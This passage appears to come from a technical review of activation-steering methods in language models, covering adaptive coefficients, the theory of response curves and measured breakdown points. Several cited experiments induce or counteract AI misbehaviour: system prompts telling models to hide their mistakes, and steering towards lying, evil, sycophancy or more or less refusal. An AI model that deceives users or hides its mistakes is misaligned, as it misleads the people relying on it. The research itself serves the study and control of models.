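Steering fewer tokens throughout the answer also reduces the total amount of steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) compares steering every token with steering only 20% of them to reduce toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 48.6 with every token steered and 27.2 with 20% steered. Steering 20% of tokens also produced three quarters less repetition than steering every token. But GPT-5-mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only slightly more often, 39.6% of the time with 20% steered compared with 38.4% with every token steered.

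### Measuring how much steering would change the next word

A fixed schedule can't tell whether the answer already shows the behaviour. Dynamic Activation Composition, the method that Scalena and colleagues propose, checks this at every token. It runs the model once without steering and once with a coefficient of 2, keeps the most likely next tokens from both runs, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The coefficient is then

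α_t = min(KL(p_unsteered ‖ p_steered), 2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_unsteered · log(p_unsteered / p_steered), which is zero when the two distributions agree.

Suppose the candidates for the first word are "Two" and "Due". Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 without steering, and 0.2 and 0.8 with strong steering. The coefficient equals the divergence, which is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. Later, when the answer is already in Italian, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.40 without steering and 0.65 and 0.35 with it. The coefficient is then about 0.005.

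Scalena and colleagues steered Mistral 7B towards one of four languages and, at the same time, towards unsafe or informal answers. Their method usually gave a better trade-off between the target behaviours and perplexity than a constant or linearly falling coefficient. Constant coefficients were competitive only when set separately for each property, at 1 for language and informality and 1.5 for unsafe answers. The evidence for better fluency is weaker than it appears because it relies on the same doubtful perplexity measure as before.

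The coefficients usually fell sharply after the first few tokens, and for language they fell once the model had written a few complete words. This fits the good results of short prefixes, and it may explain why one token was too few for Italian.

The method needs extra forward passes for every token. It also uses a divergence directly as the steering coefficient, although the two have no natural common scale, so a cap of 2 can allow strong steering with one vector and have a negligible effect with another. Zhu and Zhu kept the cap at 2 when they tested the method in OLMo, so a tuned cap might have done better.

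### Strength set by a probe

A probe can estimate how much of the behaviour is present from the current activation, without a second forward pass. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, do this for truthfulness, using the outputs of selected attention heads. If p is the probe's estimate that a head's output comes from a truthful answer, the coefficient is

α(1 − p + b)

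where α and b are constants. With α = 12 and b = 0, the coefficient is 1.2 when p = 0.9 and 10.8 when p = 0.1.

They tested the rule in LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combines how often answers are true with how often they are informative.

| Vectors | Constant strength | Strength set by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.6% | 29.7% |
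| Several, for different kinds of falsehood | 40.4% | 42.3% |

The unsteered model scored 23.1%. Adapting the strength added only about two points in either row, while using several vectors added about 13. The complete method increased running time by just 2%.

### Correcting only tokens that fall short

A constant coefficient also pushes tokens that already show the behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave those tokens alone. They train a classifier to separate good from bad responses, then measure each token's projection ρ = h · v̂ on the resulting unit vector v̂. If ρ is below the classifier's boundary m, they correct the token in one of two ways:

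- Steering to a target: h ← h + (s − ρ)v̂
- Steering to a mirror image: h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The target is s = μ₊ + ασ₊, where μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the good responses' projections.

With a boundary of 10, a target of 16 and α = 1 in the mirror rule, both rules move a token at 4 to 16. The target rule also moves a token at 9 to 16, but the mirror rule moves it only to 11. Neither rule moves a token at 12, because it is already past the boundary. The capping method of Lu and colleagues also leaves tokens past the boundary unchanged, but it moves the others only as far as the boundary.

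The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to hide their mistakes or to dismiss users' feelings, then used steering to counteract those instructions. A judge model scored behaviour (honesty or compassion) and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the behaviour score followed by coherence.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Constant | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
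| Honesty, Llama | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Honesty, Qwen | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Compassion, Llama | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Compassion, Qwen | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

Neither selective rule consistently restored the behaviour better than a constant coefficient. Their main benefit was that they preserved more of the model's capability. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. Compassion steering lowered this by 7 points with the constant coefficient, by 4 with the target rule and hardly at all with the mirror rule. Part of this benefit may come from weaker steering, since the mirror rule also produced the least compassion in Llama.

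Honesty steering shows how the approach can fail. It lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points with the constant coefficient, 16 with the target rule and 3 with the mirror rule. Exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, but many of their tokens fell below the boundary, so the target rule corrected them anyway. The corrections were large because the target lay 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest responses. That standard deviation was measured on averages over whole responses, though, which vary less than single tokens do. The mirror rule did less harm because it barely moves a token just below the boundary. Checking where ordinary text lies relative to the boundary is useful before applying such a rule.

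The selective rules led to less repetition in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within Llama's replies rose from about 4% to 18% with the constant coefficient, rose less with the target rule, and stayed stable with the mirror rule. Neither rule measurably slowed the model.

These results came from steering both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens Llama generated, honesty under the constant coefficient reached 38 instead of 75, probably because the instruction to deceive remained unchanged in the cache. Prefix Steering also leaves the earlier prompt untouched, so it might also be less effective against such instructions.

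### Strengths learned from prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte use prompting as a model for how strength should vary. Since an instruction changes some tokens' activations much more than others, they train a steering rule to do the same:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The middle factor sets the strength for each token. If w · h + b is negative, the token is not steered. The coefficient α controls the overall strength.

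The researchers first instruct the model to show a trait and have it answer questions. They keep the coherent answers that show the trait, then run the model on the same text without the instruction. They adjust w, b and v until the steered activations are as close as possible to those from the run with the instruction. They train a constant vector in the same way, so comparing the two isolates the effect of varying the strength.

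The next table shows trait scores from 0 to 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers adjusted α so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

| Model | One layer, constant | One layer, learned | All layers, constant | All layers, learned | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
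| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Learned strengths clearly helped when steering one layer. When steering all layers, constant vectors did about as well as learned strengths, perhaps because later layers had redistributed the change among tokens. Steering all layers also helped more than varying the strength at one layer.

The learned strengths had a much larger advantage on formatting instructions. With one steered layer, Gemma-2-2B followed 55% of the instructions using learned strengths and 11% using a constant vector. The unsteered model also scored 11%, so the constant vector had practically no effect. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed α at 1 for both methods, so a larger coefficient might have narrowed the gap. For these instructions, they trained both methods to make the successful answers more probable, which usually worked better than training them to imitate the prompted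 activations.

Varying the strength didn't always help. When all layers of Mistral-7B were steered, the model followed 69% of the formatting instructions with constant vectors and 61% with learned strengths, though its text was slightly less coherent with the constant vectors. On AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector trained to imitate prompting at one layer scored 0.903 out of 2, compared with 0.900 for learned strengths. Learning the strengths also requires a new set of prompted answers and a training run for each behaviour, whereas steering only the first few tokens can reuse an existing difference-of-means vector.

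## What theory predicts as strength rises

Researchers have mostly found good strengths by trial and error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead derive what should happen as the coefficient grows. They solve a simplified language model exactly, work out what very strong steering does to a real transformer, and test the predictions on eleven models.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and one output vector w for each token. It has no layers, attention or normalisation. A token's score is w · h, and the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a difference-of-means vector, so it resembles steering a transformer just before its output step.

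Assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities p(z | context) equal the frequencies in the training data. The score of token z is then log p(z | context), plus a constant that is the same for every token. Because v is a difference of means, adding αv raises the score of z by αM(z), again up to a shared constant, where

M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over positive contexts − the same average over negative contexts

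Constants shared by all tokens cancel when the model computes probabilities, which leaves

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results so they sum to one. A token with M = 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after positive contexts as after negative ones (comparing geometric means), and one with M = −1 is 0.37 times as likely.

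Suppose we steer towards joy, and the model has only three possible next words after "I feel". "Joyful" has M = 2 and a starting probability of 0.05, "happy" has M = 1 and 0.15, and "tired" has M = −1 and 0.80. At α = 1, the products are 0.05 × e² = 0.369, 0.15 × e = 0.408 and 0.80 × e⁻¹ = 0.294. Dividing each by their sum, 1.071, gives the probabilities in the table.

| α | "joyful" | "happy" | "tired" | Both joy words | Average M |
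|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.972 | 0.028 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.200 | −0.55 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.381 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.281 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.98 |

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

"Happy" becomes more likely up to about α = 1 and then less likely, even though the vector favours it. The derivative of the formula explains why:

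rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the tokens' current, steered probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising. At α ≈ 1.16 it passes 1, the M of "happy", and the probability of "happy" peaks at 0.386. Beyond that point, probability shifts from "happy" to "joyful".

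As the steering strength α increases, tokens with the highest M always become more likely, and those with the lowest M always become less likely. The probability of every other token peaks exactly once. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, nearly all have such a peak, but many of the peaks are at negative α, so positive steering only makes those tokens less likely.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that every token of the target concept peaks at a larger α than every other token. The proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains tokens of only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other context. In their example, the concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Under these assumptions, M is positive for every target token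 and zero or negative for every other token.

A token from an unrelated concept can gain probability at first. For example, Greek letters have M = 0 if the target is lowercase and all the negative contexts are uppercase. In the joy example, a rare word with M = 0 would become about 15% more likely by α = 0.47, because "tired" loses probability faster than the joy words gain it. The rare word's probability would then fall towards zero. According to the paper's text, the probability of unrelated concepts returns to its unsteered value, but the formula in the paper's theorem gives zero.

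The peaks suggest a useful range of strengths, where the model favours the concept but still has several words to choose from. At α = 1, both joy words are common, but at α = 5 the model writes "joyful" 98% of the time.

### Why the concept follows an S-shaped curve

Let F be the total probability of all target tokens. From the rate of change above, it follows that

slope of log(F/(1 − F)) = average M of the target tokens − average M of the other tokens

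The slope is always positive, because target tokens have positive M and the others don't. In the joy example, it is 2.25 at α = 0 and stays between 2 and 3 at every strength. The log-odds therefore rise in nearly a straight line, so the probability follows a nearly logistic (S-shaped) curve. The curve would be exactly logistic if all target tokens had the same M and all others shared a lower one.

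A vector can therefore seem useless when the coefficient is merely too small. If the joy words started at a combined probability of 0.001, their log-odds would be −6.9. With a slope of 2.25, their probability would still be below 1% at α = 1 and would reach one half only at α ≈ 3.

Researchers had seen this shape before there was a theory for it. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Mistral and Llama 2 models towards concepts such as humour and creativity. They found that the presence of a concept roughly followed a tanh curve, a logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

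Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive the same curve from a different assumption, that the model represents the log-odds of a concept linearly along a direction in its activations. Adding a vector then adds a constant to the log-odds, while examples in the prompt add evidence:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−s)

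Here N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the behaviour, b is the starting tendency, and a, γ and s are constants fitted to the model's answers. If a = 2, b = −4 and the prompt has no examples, the behaviour reaches 50% probability at α = 2. If the prompt has examples that add 2 to the log-odds, it reaches 50% at α = 1. So a coefficient that is too weak for one prompt can be more than enough for another.

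Tests of the formula used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and yes/no questions about five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples per prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. But the main tests covered only coefficients for which the behaviour rose steadily, from −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. This is good evidence for the S-shape within that range, but the formula doesn't predict where the range ends.

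### Why prediction loss grows with the square of α

Prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss on its training data. Any change to its probabilities therefore raises the loss, and the curve is flat at α = 0. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that

rise in loss ≈ ½ · α² · (variance of M)

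where the variance weights tokens by their unsteered probabilities and is averaged over contexts. In the joy example the variance is 0.85. The exact rise in loss is 0.0045 at α = 0.1 and 0.0187 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength makes the loss grow about fourfold. The approximation gets worse as α grows. At α = 1 it gives 0.42, while the true rise is 0.62.

The square law doesn't depend on disjoint concepts or perfect training. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study vectors added just before the output layer of an ordinary language model. They prove that, for small vectors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores. A vector that raised all scores equally would not change the predictions, whatever its length. Entesari and colleagues penalise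 this quantity instead of vector length when they optimise steering vectors for a reward.

But a prediction that differs from the unsteered model's isn't always worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, and this does depend on measuring loss on data that the model already predicts perfectly. On other text, the slope of the loss at α = 0 is

average M under the model's predictions − average M of the tokens that actually follow

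Suppose the writers of some diaries continue "I feel" with "joyful" 10% of the time, "happy" 30% and "tired" 60%. Their average M is −0.10, compared with −0.55 for the model, so the slope is −0.45 and weak steering towards joy lowers the loss, by 0.04 at α = 0.1. Improvements on a particular task, such as the higher multiple-choice accuracy that Wang and Koehn measured, therefore don't contradict the theorem.

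### Very strong steering in a real transformer

In the simplified model, the loss keeps growing as α does, because the probability of every token except those with the highest M goes to zero. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise their activations. If we add αv at some layer, the activation after the last layer is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Because those layers normalise their inputs, R(α) can't grow without limit. αv can, so it eventually dwarfs the other two terms, and after the final normalisation only its direction remains:

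token scores → W · Norm(v) as α → ∞

W is the output matrix. When α is large and negative, −v replaces v. For example, if h + R(α) is never longer than 500, an edit of length 5,000 leaves the final activation within 6 degrees of v.

When α is very large, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Increasing α further changes almost nothing, so the loss levels off, but at a poor value. Because the model now gives the same token probabilities for every prompt, it can't predict text better than a table of token frequencies would, and it usually does much worse.

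The limit may also explain why strongly steered text is repetitive. If the vector is added at every token, each new token comes from the same distribution, so a model that always picks the most likely token repeats one token forever. Applying the logit lens to the vector gives this distribution before any steering.

The proof assumes that the steering vector is added at every token. The limit doesn't apply to predictions made at an unsteered token, because that token's own activation contains no αv. This may partly explain why models tolerate larger coefficients when researchers steer only the last prompt token.

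Unlike the results for the simplified model, this result doesn't require perfect training or disjoint concepts. But it describes only what happens at very large α, and doesn't give the α at which the output starts to become less related to the prompt.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a different explanation for why the effect of steering levels off. They compared the probabilities of matched answers with and without a concept in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The log-odds rose roughly in a straight line at first, then bent and became flat. They propose that activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers can't reliably process an activation that steering has pushed out of it. Their formula is

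log-odds = (aα + β) · D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

D is close to 1 near α₀ and shrinks as steering moves the activation out of the region. The formula fits with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but it has six adjustable constants for positive strengths alone, which makes a smooth curve easy to fit.

Normalisation explains the levelling off without adjustable constants, although an activation could also leave its normal region well before the limit applies. The two explanations differ at the extremes. With RMSNorm, reversing v reverses the sign of every score, so if "joyful" ends up 3 ahead of "tired" in log-odds under very strong positive steering, it must end up 3 behind under very strong negative steering. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the log-odds return to the same value b on both sides if D shrinks fast enough (p above ½). Measuring single tokens at both extremes would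 help decide between the two explanations.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters: a one-layer model they trained, three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts: eight character traits or moods (apathy, depression, evil, humour, impoliteness, joy, lying and optimism), three topics (mathematics, coding and medicine), and sycophancy.

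For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 positive texts. The negative texts were usually 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. In some experiments, the negative texts showed the opposite concept instead. The researchers averaged the activations over each text and added the resulting vector at one layer, to all tokens of the prompt.

#### Single tokens

They tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. In middle and late layers, most of these rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as predicted. The pattern also appeared when they made the vector from only ten texts of each kind and when they steered only the last prompt token.

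The tokens that dominated at large α usually had the highest M when the researchers steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered a middle one. We would expect this because the theory leaves out all later layers. At early layers, the tokens that rose were less often related to the concept.

Most of the winning words fit their concept. Steering towards joy produced "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and steering towards mathematics produced "algebra" and "Pythagorean". For lying, the words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Writing "thieves" isn't lying, so a list of words represents some behaviours poorly.

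#### Concepts in generated text

At each strength, the models wrote 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each one expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped for middle and late layers, but the paper's appendix calls the prediction only partially confirmed. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and early layers were erratic.

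In some cases the curve dipped because, over a range of strengths, a hyphen or full stop became the most likely next token and the text degenerated without expressing the concept. The three-word example can reproduce this failure if "joyful" is replaced with a full stop that has the same M of 2. "Happy" is then the only joy word, so the probability of the concept rises from 0.15 to 0.38, then falls to 0.28 and 0.02. The S-shape depends on M being positive only for target tokens, which the simplified model guarantees by assuming that concepts are disjoint. In real text, a punctuation mark that is common in the positive examples can have a high M without belonging to the concept.

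The judge caused another dip. As Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, it first wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil, producing an early spike. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of this spike.

The judge's original prompt allowed any word linked to the concept to count, even if the text made no sense. A score near 100% can therefore mean the model is writing a meaningless string of joyful words. This scoring rule suits a test of the theory because the theory is about word probabilities.

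#### Prediction loss

The researchers measured loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, loss was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. This is their most consistent result, perhaps because web text resembles the models' training data. MMLU accuracy also fell as they steered the models further towards evil.

### Choosing a coefficient in two steps

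Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the search for α:

1. Find α⋆, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Between 0 and α⋆, choose the strength at which the concept appears most often while a measure of quality, such as the rise in loss, stays within a fixed limit.

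They don't give a numerical threshold for α⋆ or compare the rule with an ordinary search. One way to apply the first step is to steer several unrelated prompts and compare their next-token probabilities. If these become nearly identical, α is too large.

The square law can give a starting point for the second step. If the loss rises by 0.01 at α = 1 and the limit on the rise is 0.05, the law predicts that the rise will reach the limit at about α = √5 ≈ 2.2. The law holds only near α = 0, so the loss at 2.2 still needs measuring.

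If the concept's curve is S-shaped, the rule selects the largest α within the limit, but a smaller one may be nearly as good. In the joy example, raising α from 1 to 2 moves the probability of the joy words from 0.73 to 0.97 and the increase in loss from 0.62 to 2.47. Where the curve dips, as it did with punctuation, the largest permitted α may not be the best, so several smaller values are worth testing.

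## Measured response curves and the point where output breaks

The theory describes next-token probabilities, but most people who steer a model want to change whole answers. As steering strength increases, free-form answers usually go through three stages: no visible change, then the intended behaviour in readable text, then repetitive or incoherent text. The middle stage can be narrow, and it starts and ends at different strengths for different prompts.

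### The Eiffel Tower experiment

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers took a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower and added its direction, rescaled to length one, at layer 15 of 32. They first tried two prompts by hand:

| Prompt | α = 8 | α = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
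| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

They then tested a range of coefficients on 50 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens. As in Bao and colleagues' tests, each answer received separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. With small coefficients, the scores matched those of the unsteered model. At about half the typical activation norm, the concept score rose and the other two fell abruptly. With larger coefficients, the concept score fell too, because the model wrote strings such as "E E E E".

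The best coefficient was roughly 9.5, about twice the feature's largest recorded activation of 4.77. Activation norms in this model are about equal to the layer number, so the norm at layer 15 is about 15. The best relative strength is therefore c ≈ 0.64, which "half the norm" rounds down.

In a larger test with 400 prompts, the average scores at this coefficient were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score, again the harmonic mean of the three, averaged 0.44. An answer's overall score is zero if any of the three is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on at least one measure. Telling the unsteered model to mention the tower in every answer gave an average overall score of 1.67.

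A single coefficient may not work for every example. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) states this problem formally for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Each example needs its own minimum strength. If any of these minimums is higher than the largest strength that keeps every output coherent, no constant strength works for all the examples.

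#### Clamping and sampling

Clamping the feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed vector increased mentions of the tower without harming fluency or instruction following. AxBench, by contrast, had found clamping less effective than addition in Gemma models.

If the researchers used the same formula as Templeton and colleagues, clamping a feature to a value never steers more strongly than adding that value. The improvement must then come from weaker steering at tokens where the feature is already active. This fits one of the researchers' suggestions, that an excessively active feature triggers others that suppress it, but they didn't test that suggestion.

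Sampling settings also affect when the text breaks. Repetition fell with a lower temperature (0.5 instead of 1.0), which makes the model favour probable tokens more strongly, and a penalty on tokens it had already used. Fluency and instruction following improved, and the concept score didn't fall. A coefficient tuned with a repetition penalty may therefore be too strong without one.

The researchers optimised separate coefficients for two features and then for eight, spread over layers 11 to 23, but the overall score was only marginally better than when steering one. They suspect that the features were redundant, or that the noisy scores kept the search from finding the best combination.

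### Why Golden Gate Claude tolerated larger multiples

Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, whereas the Eiffel Tower feature worked best at about twice its maximum. Coefficients above 20, about four times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum, almost always produced gibberish in Llama. Ten times that maximum would have been a coefficient of 48, or c ≈ 3.2.

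The difference between clamping and adding explains very little of this gap. On ordinary text, the bridge feature's activation lies between zero and its maximum, so clamping it to 10 times the maximum adds 9 to 10 times that maximum.

The unit is a more likely explanation. To convert a multiple of the maximum into relative strength, we need to know the maximum as a fraction of the activation norm. In Llama, that fraction was about 0.32. If it was 0.06 for the bridge feature, clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum would give c ≈ 0.6, about the same as the best setting in Llama.

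Readers can't check this from the paper. Templeton and colleagues rescaled activations so that their average squared length equals the number of coordinates, but Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size. They also trained the autoencoder with a penalty on large feature activations. This tends to lower the recorded maximum, so a given multiple of it would be a smaller push.

The maximum isn't a typical value for a feature either. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text that activates the bridge feature is unrelated to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings.

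Claude 3 Sonnet may also tolerate stronger steering than an 8-billion-parameter model, and an autoencoder with 34 million features may contain a better direction. The evidence differs too, since the Eiffel Tower scores are averages over hundreds of prompts, while the Golden Gate conversations are examples that people chose to share.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of targets. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, formatting habits, and harmful tendencies such as deception. They used difference-of-means vectors with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100.

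Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, even at low coefficients, perhaps because a coefficient of 1 already adds the full difference between the two groups of examples. Both approached zero at the largest coefficients. Coherence averaged 49 across all steered answers, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44, compared with about 80.

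The results for different types of behaviour are harder to interpret because the two analyses disagree. In the sweep, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. But in the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 91 under steering and stock characters scored 67. The two analyses may have used different coefficients. Public figures did badly under steering in both, and in the comparison they scored 51 with steering and 89 with prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie.

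They also found that vectors made from more examples worked best at larger coefficients, and took this as a sign of better vectors. Part of the effect may come from the vectors being shorter. Random differences between examples average out as the number of examples grows, which shortens the vector, so the same coefficient adds less. Measuring the length of the added vector would separate the two explanations.

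### Predicting the threshold of a feature

*Look Before You Steer* measures the smallest coefficient at which steering with each feature raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, at coefficients from 2 to 10 with a median of 3. The layer and behaviour were the same for all of them, so activation norms can't explain the fivefold range.

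The autoencoder's weights alone predicted part of the range in required strength. Features whose directions lay close to many others usually needed less. For example, if the cosine between two feature directions is 0.4, adding the first with a coefficient of 5 also moves the activation by 2 along the second. If both encourage refusal, the model reaches the threshold at a lower coefficient. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features.

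The rank correlation between the density of neighbours and the required coefficient was −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. It was weaker in Llama, about −0.2, and disappeared near the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. These correlations are useful for choosing which features to try first, but a regression on the same measures explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient's value.

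The paper reports that geometry predicts whether a feature in Qwen3-8B is steerable at all, but the correlation is positive, at 0.28. Features with close neighbours were therefore harder to steer, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma and Llama. This is a bigger problem than the paper suggests, so the geometric rule needs testing on each new model and autoencoder.

### Models that recover in mid-answer

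A steered answer can also start badly and then improve. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated feature. In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, although the steering was still on.

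Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in under 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers. The method counts only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that drift back to the topic without comment.

For these figures, the researchers set the strength separately for each feature so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Recovery was most common just below this strength, where the text had gone off topic but the model could still write coherently. When the researchers used the same strength for every feature, restarts peaked at only 2.7%, because that strength was too weak for some features and produced gibberish with others.

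A model seems able to notice that its answer has gone off topic just by reading the text, without detecting the added vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers into an unsteered run of the same model. The unsteered model restarted the answer in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and nearly all of its corrections succeeded.

The researchers see more evidence of resistance in the text that follows a restart. Relevance scores for text written under steering averaged 8.7 with no special context, 30.4 after on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. But the third group contained only answers that the judge had already counted as successful recoveries, while the second had no such filter, so this selection could explain some of the remaining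 difference.

The 70B model may also have had an easier task because the researchers steered it at a relative depth of 0.41, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 in the other models. This left a larger share of its layers to correct the change.

Recovery is too rare to affect most average scores, but it matters when interpreting individual answers. A judge given only the first few sentences would miss it, and a single score for the whole answer would combine the two attempts.

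### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, or how little of it is needed, from its efficacy, or how large its effect can become. The same distinction is useful for steering. A simple response curve is

effect = E · αˢ / (αˢ + mˢ)

where E is the largest possible effect, m is the coefficient that produces half of it, and s sets how steep the curve is. A lower m means higher potency, and a higher E means higher efficacy.

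Comparing two situations at a single coefficient mixes the two. Suppose steering has E = 100% and s = 2 both in chat and when the model works as an agent, but m is 10 in chat and 5 for the agent:

| α | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 80% | 94% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 94% | 98% | 1.05 |

Someone who tested only α = 5 might conclude that steering affects agents 2.5 times as strongly, although its largest possible effect is the same.

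*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured full response curves for steering that makes models refuse more or less often. The models answered either in an ordinary chat or as agents that could call tools over several turns. The table gives the coefficient at the midpoint of each fitted curve.

| Model and target | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
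| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

Steering was more potent in the agent than in chat in four of the six cases, about equally potent in one, and less potent only in Llama. Under a stricter rule about which strengths to include, the confidence interval for Llama's shift just reaches zero. A coefficient tuned in chat can therefore be much too strong for an agent.

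Differences in activation norms explain little of this drop in the midpoints. Norms were 9 to 14% lower in the agent, which would lower the midpoints by about the same percentage if only steering strength relative to the norm mattered, but the midpoints for Qwen2.5-7B fell by 37% and 64%.

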